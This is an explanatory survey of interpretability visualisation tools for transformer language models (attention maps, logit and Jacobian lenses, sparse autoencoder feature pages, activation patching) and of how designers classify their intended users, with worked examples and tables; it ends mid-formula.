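# Visualisation tools for interpreting transformer language models: intended users and design goals

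## What do these tools show, and what must a reader know to follow them?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most of today's large language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns text into long lists of numbers, revises them layer by layer, and uses the last list to score every word that could come next. Nobody can read these lists directly, so visualisation tools draw selected parts of them as lines between words, heatmaps, scatterplots or pages of examples. Users can filter the picture and click through to more detail.

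People with different backgrounds use these tools. Practitioners build, fine-tune, prompt or deploy language models and want them to work better. Linguists ask how a model handles grammar and meaning. Domain experts, such as chemists or doctors, know their subject but often not the model. Interpretability researchers study how a model computes its outputs, and newcomers want to learn what a language model is. The tools show all of them much the same few internal quantities.

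### From a sentence to a prediction

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains its browser tool for non-experts with the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". A model first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then looks up a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each token. In the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, each vector has 1,600 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

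The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Its attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that is already there, so the vector at a position works as a running total, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and many others call the residual stream. The value of that total after a given layer is the hidden state for that token at that layer. (Papers also say "activation".)

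After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Rome" gets the highest probability. The model makes this calculation at every position, so it also predicts what follows "The Colosseum is". To produce a longer reply, the software appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs the whole model again.

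A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model produces 480 hidden states. If each is a vector of 1,600 numbers, that makes 768,000 numbers, not counting the attention weights. Every tool has to leave out nearly all of them, and the types of visualisation differ mainly in what they show.

### Attention weights and BertViz

An attention head computes three shorter vectors from each token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

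$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. In GPT-style models the sum runs only over token $i$ and the tokens before it, because the design blocks access to later text. In BERT, a 2018 model from Google that reads whole sentences at once, the sum also includes later tokens.

Take the made-up sentence "The cat sat" and one head with $d = 64$, so that $\sqrt{d} = 8$. The row of weights for "sat" might come out like this:

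| Token that "sat" draws on | Query · key | Divided by 8 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 16 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| sat | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| The | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total, so the weights in a row always sum to 1. Without the division by 8, "cat" would get 99.97% of the weight, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such uneven rows leave almost no gradient for training.

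The head then mixes the value vectors in these proportions, 0.67 of the one for "cat" and so on, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the hidden state for "sat". A token's contribution to the mixture therefore depends on both its weight and the length of its value vector. If the value vector for "The" were ten times as long as the one for "cat", "The" would contribute more despite its weight of 0.09. For this reason, Ferrando and colleagues describe alternatives that multiply each weight by the length of its vector. Most attention pictures show only the weight, and researchers also disagree about whether attention weights explain a prediction at all.

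Tools usually draw attention weights either as a heatmap, with one row and one column per token and darker cells for larger weights, or as lines between two copies of the sentence placed side by side. BertViz, an open-source tool that extends a 2017 program by Llion Jones, uses lines. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes three views in BertViz and a use for each.

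The head view draws attention as lines for one or more heads in a layer, using colour to identify the head and thickness to show the weight. Vig used it to look for gender bias. GPT-2 continued "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" as though "She" were the nurse, but when "She" was replaced with "He", it continued as though "He" were the doctor. In one head, a thick line ran from "She" to "nurse", while "He" gave more weight to "doctor". Vig concluded that the model may encode a bias. This caution is justified because the demonstration rests on one pair of sentences, and the lines cannot show whether removing the head would change the continuation.

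BERT-Large has 24 layers with 16 heads each, which makes 384 attention patterns for every input. BertViz's model view shows these patterns as thumbnails in a table, with one row per layer and one column per head. Vig's example is paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Heads that connect one sentence to the other produce cross-hatched thumbnails, so a user can spot them by shape and enlarge them. The approach works less well as models grow, and the BertViz package page advises users with larger models or inputs to display only some of the layers.

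For a selected token, the neuron view draws each step of the calculation in the table above: the query, every key, their products entry by entry, the summed scores and the final weights. Vig applied it to a GPT-2 head that gives less weight to more distant words. Nearly all the queries in that head looked alike, which suggests that the pattern hardly depends on what the words are. A handful of entries accounted for most of the decrease in weight with distance. Vig proposed that altering those entries could give a model a longer effective context for a scientific text than for a children's story, but did not try it.

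Readers new to these pictures need to know that a thick line to the first word is usually not a finding about that word. Vig noted in an earlier paper, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), that many GPT-2 heads put all their weight on the first token of the text. This seems to happen when the property a head responds to is absent. The weights in each row must sum to 1, so they cannot all be zero, and the first token receives the remainder.

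### Scatterplots of hidden states

Attention pictures leave out the hidden states. To show those, a tool reduces each hidden-state vector to two or three numbers and plots it as a point. *The Role of Interactive Visualization in Explaining (Large) NLP Models* (Brath, Keim and colleagues, 2023) describes such plots as widely used, usually with PCA or t-SNE as the projection method. The plots can hold thousands to millions of points, and people use them to check whether inputs with similar meanings get similar vectors.

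Suppose a user collects 200 sentences with the word "bank", half about rivers and half about money, and plots the hidden state for "bank" at each layer. At the input, all 200 points coincide, apart from any effect of the word's position in the sentence, because the token is the same. If they separate into two clouds by layer 6, the hidden states at that layer contain some information about the surrounding words. A cloud's location on the screen has no meaning, and the axes usually have none either, so a reader can only interpret how close points are to each other. Even that can mislead, because reducing 1,600 numbers to two discards most of the differences between points.

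### The logit lens

A scatterplot can place two hidden states near each other without any hint of what is in them. The logit lens attaches words. All hidden states in a model have the same length, so nothing prevents a user from applying the final unembedding step to a state from the middle of the network:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in a post titled *interpreting GPT*.

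In an invented example, the readings for the last token of the Colosseum prompt might be "course" at layer 4, "Italy" at layer 16 and "Rome" from layer 24 on. "Course" fits after the word "of" but does not fit the rest of the prompt, while "Italy" is on the right subject but is not a city. The standard display is a grid with tokens along one axis, layers along the other and the top word in each cell. Colour usually shows how strongly the state favours that word.

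Real grids look roughly like this, with more noise. In the original post the early layers of GPT-2 gave nonsense or shallow guesses such as a word of the right part of speech, and a fairly good guess formed somewhere in the middle. After "model with 175", the intermediate states favoured "million" before the model settled on a comma. (The true next word was "billion".)

How much the grid reveals depends on the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found nothing interpretable in the plain logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The tuned lens, which fits a small correction for each layer and applies it before the unembedding, produced readable words at earlier layers. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), is motivated by a related problem, that the plain method assumes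 all layers use the same coordinates. It estimates how a small change in a layer's hidden state changes the final hidden state at that position and later ones, averages this over a thousand prompts into one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer, and decodes $J_\ell h_\ell$ instead of $h_\ell$. It returns words the model is disposed to produce now or later in the text. Readings from the first third of the layers are still mostly noise.

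A nonsense word in a cell may therefore mean either that the hidden state holds nothing of interest or that it holds something that does not correspond to any single word in the vocabulary.

### Sparse autoencoder features

The entries of a hidden state rarely mean anything one at a time, and the individual neurons inside a layer are not much better: most respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One explanation is that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, by giving each concept a direction in the space and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that tries to recover those directions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give its two halves:

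$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The encoder takes a hidden state $x$ and returns a much longer list $f$, in which each entry is the strength of one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from the active features, and each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises feature activity, so typically fewer than 1% of the features are active on any input.

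In a toy example, hidden states have two entries, and the encoder and decoder share three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Every entry of $b_{enc}$ is −0.5, and $b_{dec}$ is zero. For $x = (2, 0.3)$, the encoder computes 1.5, −0.2 and −2.8, and ReLU leaves (1.5, 0, 0). The decoder then returns (1.5, 0). If the first feature tends to be active on words about cooking, a tool would display "cooking, 1.5" but not the lost remainder, (0.5, 0.3). Real autoencoders also lose part of the hidden state. Ferrando and colleagues cite a measurement in which this error was between 1% and 15% of the variance in the hidden states.

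A typical autoencoder has 16,384 to 262,144 features, so tools give each feature its own page. The best-known collection is Neuronpedia, a website where readers can search more than 50 million features and other vectors. A page shows the text passages that activate the feature most, the output tokens it makes more or less likely, and its density, which is the share of tokens on which it is active. On Neuronpedia, one feature of Google's Gemma 3 27B model is labelled "documentation links and related topics" and has a density of 0.006%, about six tokens in every 100,000. The feature raises the scores of "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation". It lowers the score of "documentation", which makes sense because a link to documentation is more likely to be followed by a page title than by the same word again.

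The label is the least trustworthy part of the page. For many features, Neuronpedia produced it by asking GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 to summarise the top passages. Kim and colleagues warn that such explanations often misdescribe what the feature responds to, and that the scores meant to catch bad explanations also come from language models. Reading a few of the passages lets a user check the label in a way that no score can replace.

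### Reading a state and changing it

Attention maps, scatterplots, logit-lens grids and feature pages all display a model's computation without changing how it runs. They can show that information is present in a hidden state, but not whether the model uses it. In the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" might appear at layer 16 as a by-product, while the model produces "Rome" in some other way. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of how certain transformers handle longer problems than they met in training, makes the same point about its own logit-lens results, so it pairs them with interventions.

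Activation patching is the standard intervention, and it takes three runs. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". The first two runs process these prompts normally. The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the software replaces the hidden state at one layer and one position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that state alone contained enough information about the difference between the prompts to change the answer.

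To measure a patch's effect, researchers choose a measure $M$ of the output and subtract its value without the patch from its value with it. In an invented example, the probability of "Paris" is 0.02 in the ordinary Colosseum run and 0.70 after a patch at the landmark's last token in layer 10, so the effect is 0.68. If the same patch in layer 30 gives 0.03, the effect is 0.01, and the information the model needed from that position had already moved elsewhere. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that each combination of layer and position needs a full extra run, so a complete map of a ten-token prompt in a 40-layer model takes 400 extra runs.

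*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports an experiment of this type. The source prompt was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the target prompt had "actor" in place of "linguist". In early layers, the answer changed when the patch was at the subject of the first sentence, and in late layers when it was at the final token. A plot of such results can have the same axes as a logit-lens grid, tokens by layers, so a reader has to check which one is shown. Colour in a logit-lens grid shows how strongly a state favours a word, while colour in a patching plot shows how far the output moved when the state was replaced.

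Patching results depend on the choice of prompts, the measure and the size of the patched component. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats advice from earlier methodological work to treat a positive result as evidence that a component contributes causally under one set-up, not as an account of the model's whole algorithm. Some variants overwrite a state with zeros or random noise, and Ferrando and colleagues caution that this can push a model into conditions that never occur in normal use. They also describe self-repair, in which later components compensate for the damage, so that an important component appears to do nothing.

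Users can read about a feature on its feature page or use it to change the text a model generates, a technique called steering. In steering, the user adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state while the model writes. Researchers have flipped the sentiment of generated text by subtracting a "sentiment" direction in this way. Attribution graphs, which show the estimated influence of features on one another, come from the same line of research.

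### When a picture is the wrong method

All of these quantities can also go into a table or a statistical test, which is sometimes the better choice. Brath and colleagues hold that interactive pictures suit problems that are hard to state mathematically, because an analyst can explore the model, understand it better and form a hypothesis to test later. Pictures also help to communicate a result, but they rarely confirm a hypothesis quantitatively, and for a well-defined goal such as text search, an automatic method or simple highlighting works better. This is a position paper that grew out of discussions among specialists in language processing and visualisation, and it has no measurements behind this claim, but an example illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a user of BertViz notices that one head seems to connect each word to the one before it. To find out whether it does so in general, the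 user can compute the head's average weight on the previous token over 10,000 sentences. This takes a few lines of code and gives one number, which is far more useful here than 10,000 diagrams.

The original logit-lens post, *interpreting GPT*, shows how a plot can help and how it can mislead. Its first plot coloured each cell by the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between that layer's prediction and the final one. The colours changed abruptly after the first layer, and the post concluded that the model discards its input almost at once. Two readers, algon33 and Gurkenglas, suggested plotting the difference from the input instead, because KL divergence does not behave like a distance and the first plot therefore could not show how far each layer was from the input. The new plot still showed a jump, but a much smaller one, and many input tokens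 kept a rank in the hundreds or low thousands out of about 50,000. The rare word "plasma", which the model had to copy later in the text, survived strikingly well. The post guesses that early layers preserve surprising tokens, but notes that "G" and "PT" did not survive in the same way when they first appeared in another passage, and leaves the question open.

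## Which groups of users do designers have in mind?

Designers were already sorting users into groups before transformers became dominant in language processing. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presented a tool for recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time and pass a hidden state from each word to the next. It defined three user roles, based on initial meetings with members of a natural language processing (NLP) group and a computational biology group. Architects invent new kinds of network or modify existing ones. Trainers apply a known kind of network to a task in their own field, as a bioinformatician might. End users run a finished model on new data and mainly want to explain its results or find the fault when something goes wrong.

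"End users" here are people such as data scientists and product engineers, not members of the public. The three roles differ in how much of the model each person handles: an architect may change any part of it, a trainer deals with the main components and settings, and an end user judges whether the output makes sense. Strobelt and colleagues thought end users were the most common of the three but left them for later work. They designed for architects first and added trainers after hearing reactions to a prototype.

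*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveys the wider field with six questions: why, who, what, how, when and where. For "who", it ranks three groups by their knowledge of deep learning. Model developers know the most, model users may have a technical background but are new to neural networks, and non-experts typically know nothing about the subject. The groups overlap, and a developer may well use a beginner's tool to improve their intuition.

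The survey discusses LSTMVis among the tools for model users, although Strobelt and colleagues assumed that the architects among its users knew machine learning deeply. On Hohman and colleagues' scale, trainers would count as model users but architects would not. Transformer Explainer, a browser tool that runs GPT-2 and draws its parts, has also been classified in different ways. Lincroft and colleagues treat it as a teaching tool for non-experts and used it as the comparison in their study, but *AnimatedLLM* (2026), which describes another teaching tool, lists it among those for "researchers or more knowledgeable audiences". The term "non-expert" is therefore unclear unless designers say what the users are not expert in.

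### Two axes and three people

Brath and colleagues plot users on two axes: knowledge of the model and knowledge of the data. General users, such as someone who occasionally translates a sentence online, are low on both. Domain experts know the data well but often know little about the model. Model architects are the reverse, and data scientists fall in the middle. They assign each group its own needs. A model builder may want fine detail about structure and parameters to locate bugs. A domain expert wants to know how the model encodes concepts and which concepts or linguistic units it attends to. A general user may ask whether the model is biased and what in the training data produced a biased output.

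Three hypothetical examples show how widely users can differ along these axes. A linguist studies how BERT handles negation. A clinician gets a warning from a hospital system that analyses patients' notes. An engineer fine-tunes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on a company's support messages.

| Person | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of the data | Purpose | Access to the model's internals |
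|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguist | Some | High | Test whether the model treats "not" as a theory predicts | Full |
| Clinician | Low | High | Decide whether to act on this warning | None |
| Fine-tuning engineer | High | Some | Find out why accuracy fell on one kind of message | Full |

The first two columns put the linguist and the clinician close together, in the corner for domain experts, although the two differ in purpose, which neither axis captures. Brath and colleagues assign that corner the need to understand how the model encodes a concept, which is more or less the linguist's research question but suits the clinician badly. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), which proposes a way to design explanations around their recipients, describes a clinician who receives a high-risk alert, must respond quickly, and needs to understand the prediction just well enough to decide whether to intervene.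 A map of how the system encodes "sepsis" would not help much with that decision.

A person's position on the data axis also depends on which data the model reads. The linguist loses most of her advantage if she is given the patients' notes. Anyone who speaks English already knows a good deal about English text, so a general user of a language model is rarely at zero on this axis, whereas he might be with protein sequences.

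The last column matters even more in practice. Attention maps, scatterplots of hidden states and logit-lens grids all require software that can read the model's internals. Someone who sends prompts to a closed commercial service mostly gets text back, and even an expert can't produce an attention map from that. Developers also often keep training data closed, as Brath and colleagues note, which makes it hard for general users to trace a biased output to its source. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, present a web tool that can attempt this because its model, OLMo-2, has a public training corpus. The tool searches the corpus for documents that resemble the user's prompt. A close match is only a possible source, since the model may have learned the answer elsewhere.

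Open weights do not guarantee access either. A model with 70 billion parameters will not run in a browser, which is why many teaching tools use GPT-2 or something smaller. The National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers run experiments remotely on large open-weight models hosted on shared computers, but they have to write code. PatchLens replaces the code with dragging and dropping. Lincroft and colleagues concede that their tool depends on this service and that not every project can count on having one.

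### The case against roles

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) reject most of these groupings in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*. They argue that a role combines what a person knows with what that person needs, although the two vary separately. For example, if a system recommends a medical treatment, both the doctor and the patient fit one earlier scheme's role for "consumers" of a model. Both also fit another scheme's role for people who make decisions informed by a model, because the doctor decides what to prescribe and the patient decides whether to accept it. Yet they are likely to need different explanations. Roles also appear fixed, while a person's needs change as she gets used to a system.

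Ranking people from novice to expert can overlook relevant experience. Suresh and colleagues cite an interview study in which medical practitioners asked for a primer on AI, so a scale of machine-learning knowledge would put them near the bottom. But they drew on years of work with other clinical technologies. They understood that the AI assistant would sometimes be wrong, and they could list cases to test it on.

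The proposed replacement describes users' knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge may be formal (what a textbook teaches), instrumental (skill in using tools) or personal (lived experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social and physical setting. This gives nine types of knowledge, and one person can have several. Needs have three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives, including debugging a model, justifying an action based on its output and contesting a decision. The bottom level has five concrete tasks, such as judging whether a given prediction is reliable.

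In the medical example, the doctor has formal and instrumental knowledge of medicine and wants to justify a treatment. The patient has personal knowledge of the symptoms and may want to contest the recommendation. Both could still need to judge whether the prediction is reliable, and a designer who notices this can build one view for both, whereas a list of roles would either merge them or separate them entirely. Similarly, most schemes assign debugging to developers, but the people affected by a system's mistakes are often better placed to spot them.

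To test the framework, Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers on interpretability systems or their users. Each of the nine cells appeared in more than one paper, but the distribution was very uneven. Instrumental knowledge of machine learning appeared in 23 papers, while formal knowledge of the social setting, such as an ethicist's, appeared in 4. Debugging and justifying an action appeared in 21 papers each, and contesting a decision in 7. The framework had no place for persuading the user, which is a goal of the company deploying a system. The coding shows that the vocabulary covers the literature reasonably well, but not that designers who adopt it build better tools. The framework also leaves out access, such as permission to inspect a model's weights, because access is not a kind of knowledge.

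Roles are more useful than this critique suggests. Suresh and colleagues credit them with advancing the field, and acknowledge that most role schemes let one person play several parts. A role also carries practical information that the nine cells lack. A trainer in the LSTMVis sense, for example, probably has a dataset, can run the model and has a reason to change it. Roles also make recruitment easier, since a team can advertise for machine-learning engineers but would struggle to advertise for people with instrumental knowledge of the social setting. And crossing the nine cells with seven objectives gives 63 combinations, more than any team will design for. It is probably best to find people by role and then ask each of them what they know, what they want to do and what they can access. Describing people by what they know also helps a team find substitutes. If doctors are too busy for a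 study, Suresh and colleagues suggest medical students, who share their formal knowledge.

Any list of roles also leaves someone out. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* points out that designing for "the clinician" hides the differences among clinicians and can exclude the patient. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) uses the list in IEEE P7001, a transparency standard: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with expert witnesses. This list omits architects and trainers, and the schemes that visualisation researchers use omit certifiers and investigators. The scoresheet paper also cites interviews in which Hoffman and colleagues found that stakeholders are not always clearly distinct. Little work exists yet for some of the missing groups. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists interfaces for auditors and ways of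 presenting technical findings to policymakers as open questions.

### One set of data, three audiences

If different groups of users share needs, data extracted once from a model should be able to serve several groups. Sevastjanova and El-Assady's *WEC-Explainer* describes a pipeline built on this idea. For every word in a collection of sentences, the pipeline extracts the hidden state at each layer and a "context-0" vector, which the model produces when it receives the word alone. It can also add the model's predictions for a masked word. It then computes measures such as how similar two vectors are, or how often a word's nearest neighbours belong to the same part of speech.

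Three analyses use the pipeline and differ mainly in their choice of sentences. The first needs only a corpus in which words occur in varied contexts. It shows which layers hold which properties of a word, which can help an NLP expert choose a layer for a task. The second starts from word lists, such as male and female names or positive and negative human qualities, and shows whether the model separates the two groups in each list. Sevastjanova and El-Assady consider this relevant to people with general language knowledge. The third, meant for linguists, uses sentences containing function words such as "not" to test whether the model's predictions reflect the effect of those words.

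Sevastjanova and El-Assady write that the three groups are not clearly separated, and their own labels show this. They assign the first analysis to NLP experts in the running text but to linguists in the figure caption. The word-list plots come from an earlier workspace designed for developers and researchers (Sevastjanova, Cakmak and colleagues, 2022, *Visual Comparison of Language Model Adaptation*). A layperson could find the question interesting, but reading the plot is harder because it can show both context-0 vectors and ordinary hidden states, which do not always agree. Sevastjanova and El-Assady warn that even features that look interpretable may take knowledge of language models to interpret correctly. Reusing the extracted data takes little work, but a new audience may still need a different plot or much more explanation.

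### How designers find out what users need

In most visualisation papers, the team talks to likely users, writes down their goals, turns the goals into tasks, and designs a view for each task or group of tasks. In LSTMVis, one goal from discussions with deep-learning experts was to refine a hypothesis about what a hidden state has learned. The matching task was to find other passages in which the hidden states behave similarly, and the tool has a panel that lists them. Strobelt and colleagues put a working version online before they published the paper, and removed a second, redundant marking of the active states after comments suggested that users did not understand it.

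How much these conversations can establish depends on who takes part. The 2022 workspace is for comparing adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust a model to a task without retraining all of it. Its requirements came from a literature review and interviews with two NLP researchers, both co-authors. For *AttentionViz*, a tool for exploring attention across many inputs, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) interviewed five machine-learning researchers individually.

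| Tool | Intended users | People consulted |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMVis, by Strobelt and colleagues | Architects and trainers | Members of an NLP group and a computational biology group, then online users |
| Adapter workspace, by Sevastjanova and colleagues | Developers and researchers who adapt language models | Two NLP researchers, both co-authors |
| AttentionViz, by Yeh and colleagues | Researchers who study transformers | Four doctoral students and a professor, all interested in interpretability |
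| PatchLens, by Lincroft and colleagues | People without a background in machine-learning research | Thirteen philosophy graduate students |

The five researchers consulted for AttentionViz closely match its intended users. But they were few and already cared about interpretability, so their enthusiasm is little evidence that an engineer with a deadline would use the tool. The two co-authors who represented users in Sevastjanova and colleagues' work are weaker evidence, because they had a stake in the result and can represent the researchers who adapt models, but perhaps not the developers. However, co-authors can stay involved through many rounds of design, and Sevastjanova and colleagues describe several.

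The philosophy students worked through a programming notebook on the logit lens before the design of PatchLens began, and their feedback shaped the tool. Ten of the thirteen said they were slightly or not at all familiar with heatmaps, and several asked for a display closer to the text than the usual grid. Some also wanted to test whether the model really uses what the lens shows, which is why PatchLens includes activation patching. Researchers could also have asked for such a test, but they would probably not have struggled with a heatmap, as five of the students did. Philosophy graduate students are unusual non-experts because they have more practice in abstract argument than most people.

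Larger samples suggest that designers usually consult machine-learning experts rather than domain experts. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) examined 52 papers on visualisation tools for machine learning. About three quarters of the teams had consulted experts to identify requirements through interviews, regular meetings or joint design. Machine-learning experts took part in 26 papers and domain experts in 5, and only 5 papers included both. Teams consulted between 2 and 20 people, and in three papers the expert participants were the authors themselves. Few papers explained how they had chosen their experts or what those experts knew. Part of the imbalance comes from the sample, which only included tools meant to change some part of a machine-learning system. Many of the tools also dealt with image models. But several required knowledge of a field such as health,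 and for those the lack of domain experts is a real gap.

Recent surveys do not agree on whether users belong in a classification at all. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Computer Interaction and Visualization in Natural Language Generation Models*, sort 78 papers by whether the work concerns data, the model or the whole system, with no category for the user. Chatzimparmpas (2025), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, does count target groups, across 542 visualisation techniques for AI in general:

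| Target group | Techniques | Share of 542 |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners and domain experts | 424 | 78% |
| AI experts | 204 | 38% |
| Developers | 113 | 21% |
| Beginners | 104 | 19% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a technique can have several target groups. Most techniques address practitioners or domain experts (top row), while few teams in the 52 papers had consulted a domain expert. This may not be a mismatch, because the two surveys cover different papers. Chatzimparmpas also puts practitioners and domain experts into one category, so the count doesn't show how many techniques were meant for domain experts such as chemists or doctors.

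It is also hard to check the match afterwards, because user studies often do not report what their participants know. Of the 121 studies of explanations covered by *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), 34 reported participants' knowledge of AI. In healthcare, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) identified only 9 of 116 participant groups as having knowledge of both the medical domain and AI. The true number may be higher, because the studies did not specify AI knowledge for most of the other groups. Most participants in this literature therefore cannot be placed on Brath and colleagues' two axes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends reporting expertise in the domain, in AI and in data analysis separately, and warns that people's ratings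 of their own knowledge may be wrong.

Eidt and Feldhus argue that complex analyses exclude the developers, domain experts and policymakers who could benefit most from them. Their tool, ELIA, adds AI-written explanations to make its visualisations easier to follow. They tested it on 18 computer science undergraduates. Students new to language models answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly and the most experienced students 100%, but the correlation between experience and score was not statistically significant (0.30, p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus infer that the tool lowered the barriers for people at every level of experience. However, nearly everyone answered nearly every question correctly, which left little room for a difference to appear, and with 18 people a correlation has to reach roughly 0.47 to be significant. Even the novices were studying computer science, so the result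 is very little evidence of how well policymakers would understand the tool.

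## What do people who build and adapt models need to see?

Practitioners usually open a visualisation tool because something has gone wrong. For example, an engineer who fine-tuned a model on support messages wants to know where else it fails, which part of the system is at fault, and whether her last change helped. If correcting a label or changing a setting fixes the problem, she does not need a full account of how the model works.

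### What five researchers asked for

In *T3-Vis*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021) describe a tool for people who train and fine-tune transformers. They asked five NLP researchers what they would want to see in a tool to speed up this work, and combined the answers with a literature review to arrive at five requirements.

| What users need to see | View | What the view draws |
|---|---|---|
| How the model represents the examples | Projection view | A scatterplot of hidden states, one point per example |
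| What role each example plays in training | Projection view | A scatterplot of how confident the model was in the right answer, and how much this varied |
| What pattern each attention head follows | Attention head view | A grid of heatmaps, one per head |
| How much each head matters for the task | Attention head view | The same grid with an importance score per head, and a button to switch heads off |
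| Which input words drive a prediction, by methods other than attention | Instance investigation view | The text, with stronger colour on more important words |

The plot of training behaviour needs no hidden states at all. It uses only the probability that the model gave to the correct label after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. Confidence is the average of these probabilities and variability is their standard deviation. Three invented examples show how to read it:

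| Example | Probability of the correct label in three epochs | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.20, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.10, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Example A is easy for the model, while its answer on B keeps changing. Its answer on C is consistently wrong, so that example is either very hard or mislabelled.

For the coloured text, the tool offers two methods. The simpler one multiplies each token's input vector $x_i$ by the gradient of the score $y_c$ for a class $c$:

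$$s_i = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i} \cdot x_i$$

This estimates how far the score would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero. It assumes that the score changes linearly as the vector shrinks, which is rarely true of a deep network over so large a change.

Members of Li and colleagues' own group tried the tool on a BERT-based model that sorts documents from Yahoo Answers into ten topics. They filtered the scatterplot for misclassified documents. Those far from any cluster of correct predictions often had wrong labels, so the researchers concentrated on those inside the clusters, which were more likely to be model errors. In one case, the model had classified a business document as sport. The colouring highlighted "hockey player", "football player" and "baseball player", which the document mentioned only as job titles. In another, the names of two actors showed that the topic was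 entertainment, but the model relied on other words. To fix the model's errors, the researchers suggested adding discourse structure or encyclopaedic knowledge, which is a much larger project than correcting labels. They did not report an improved model.

Li and colleagues also presented T3-Vis to a focus group of 20 NLP researchers who regularly work with pre-trained transformers. The group liked the attention display, especially for long documents, where they found it more effective than drawing lines between tokens, as BertViz does. They also thought the coloured text gave useful clues about the model's decisions. Some expected the tool to work best for classification, because examples from other tasks form less distinct clusters, and some wanted it to handle larger datasets. Others worried about how much information a two-dimensional plot loses, and Li and colleagues agreed that this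 needs further study. The participants watched a demonstration instead of using the tool on their own problems, so their comments are first impressions. Only a few said they would like to try it on their own data.

### How fine-tuning changes attention

T3-Vis can show every head, but it leaves the user to work out how heads in different layers combine to produce a prediction. DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020), in *Attention Flows*, built a tool for this, aimed at BERT models that classify pairs of sentences. BERT puts a special classification token at the start of each input, and the classifier reads only that token's hidden state after the last layer. The tool starts from there and works backwards:

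1. It takes the classification token in the last of BERT's 12 layers and finds every token to which at least one of the 12 heads gives a weight above a threshold. The user can change the threshold. In the earlier example "The cat sat", a threshold of 0.2 would keep "cat" (0.67) and "sat" (0.24) and drop "The" (0.09).
2. It repeats the search one layer earlier for each token it kept, and continues in this way to the first layer.
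3. It draws the result as rings. The classification token is in the centre, and each ring further out is one layer earlier.
4. It does the same for the model before fine-tuning and overlays the two results. Turquoise marks what only the pre-trained model uses, purple what only the fine-tuned model uses, and orange what both use.

Above the sentence, each word gets up to five circles as a summary of its influence:

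$$I_\ell(w) = \frac{1}{L-\ell+1}\sum_{m=\ell}^{L} 0.5^{\,L-m}\, c_m(w)$$

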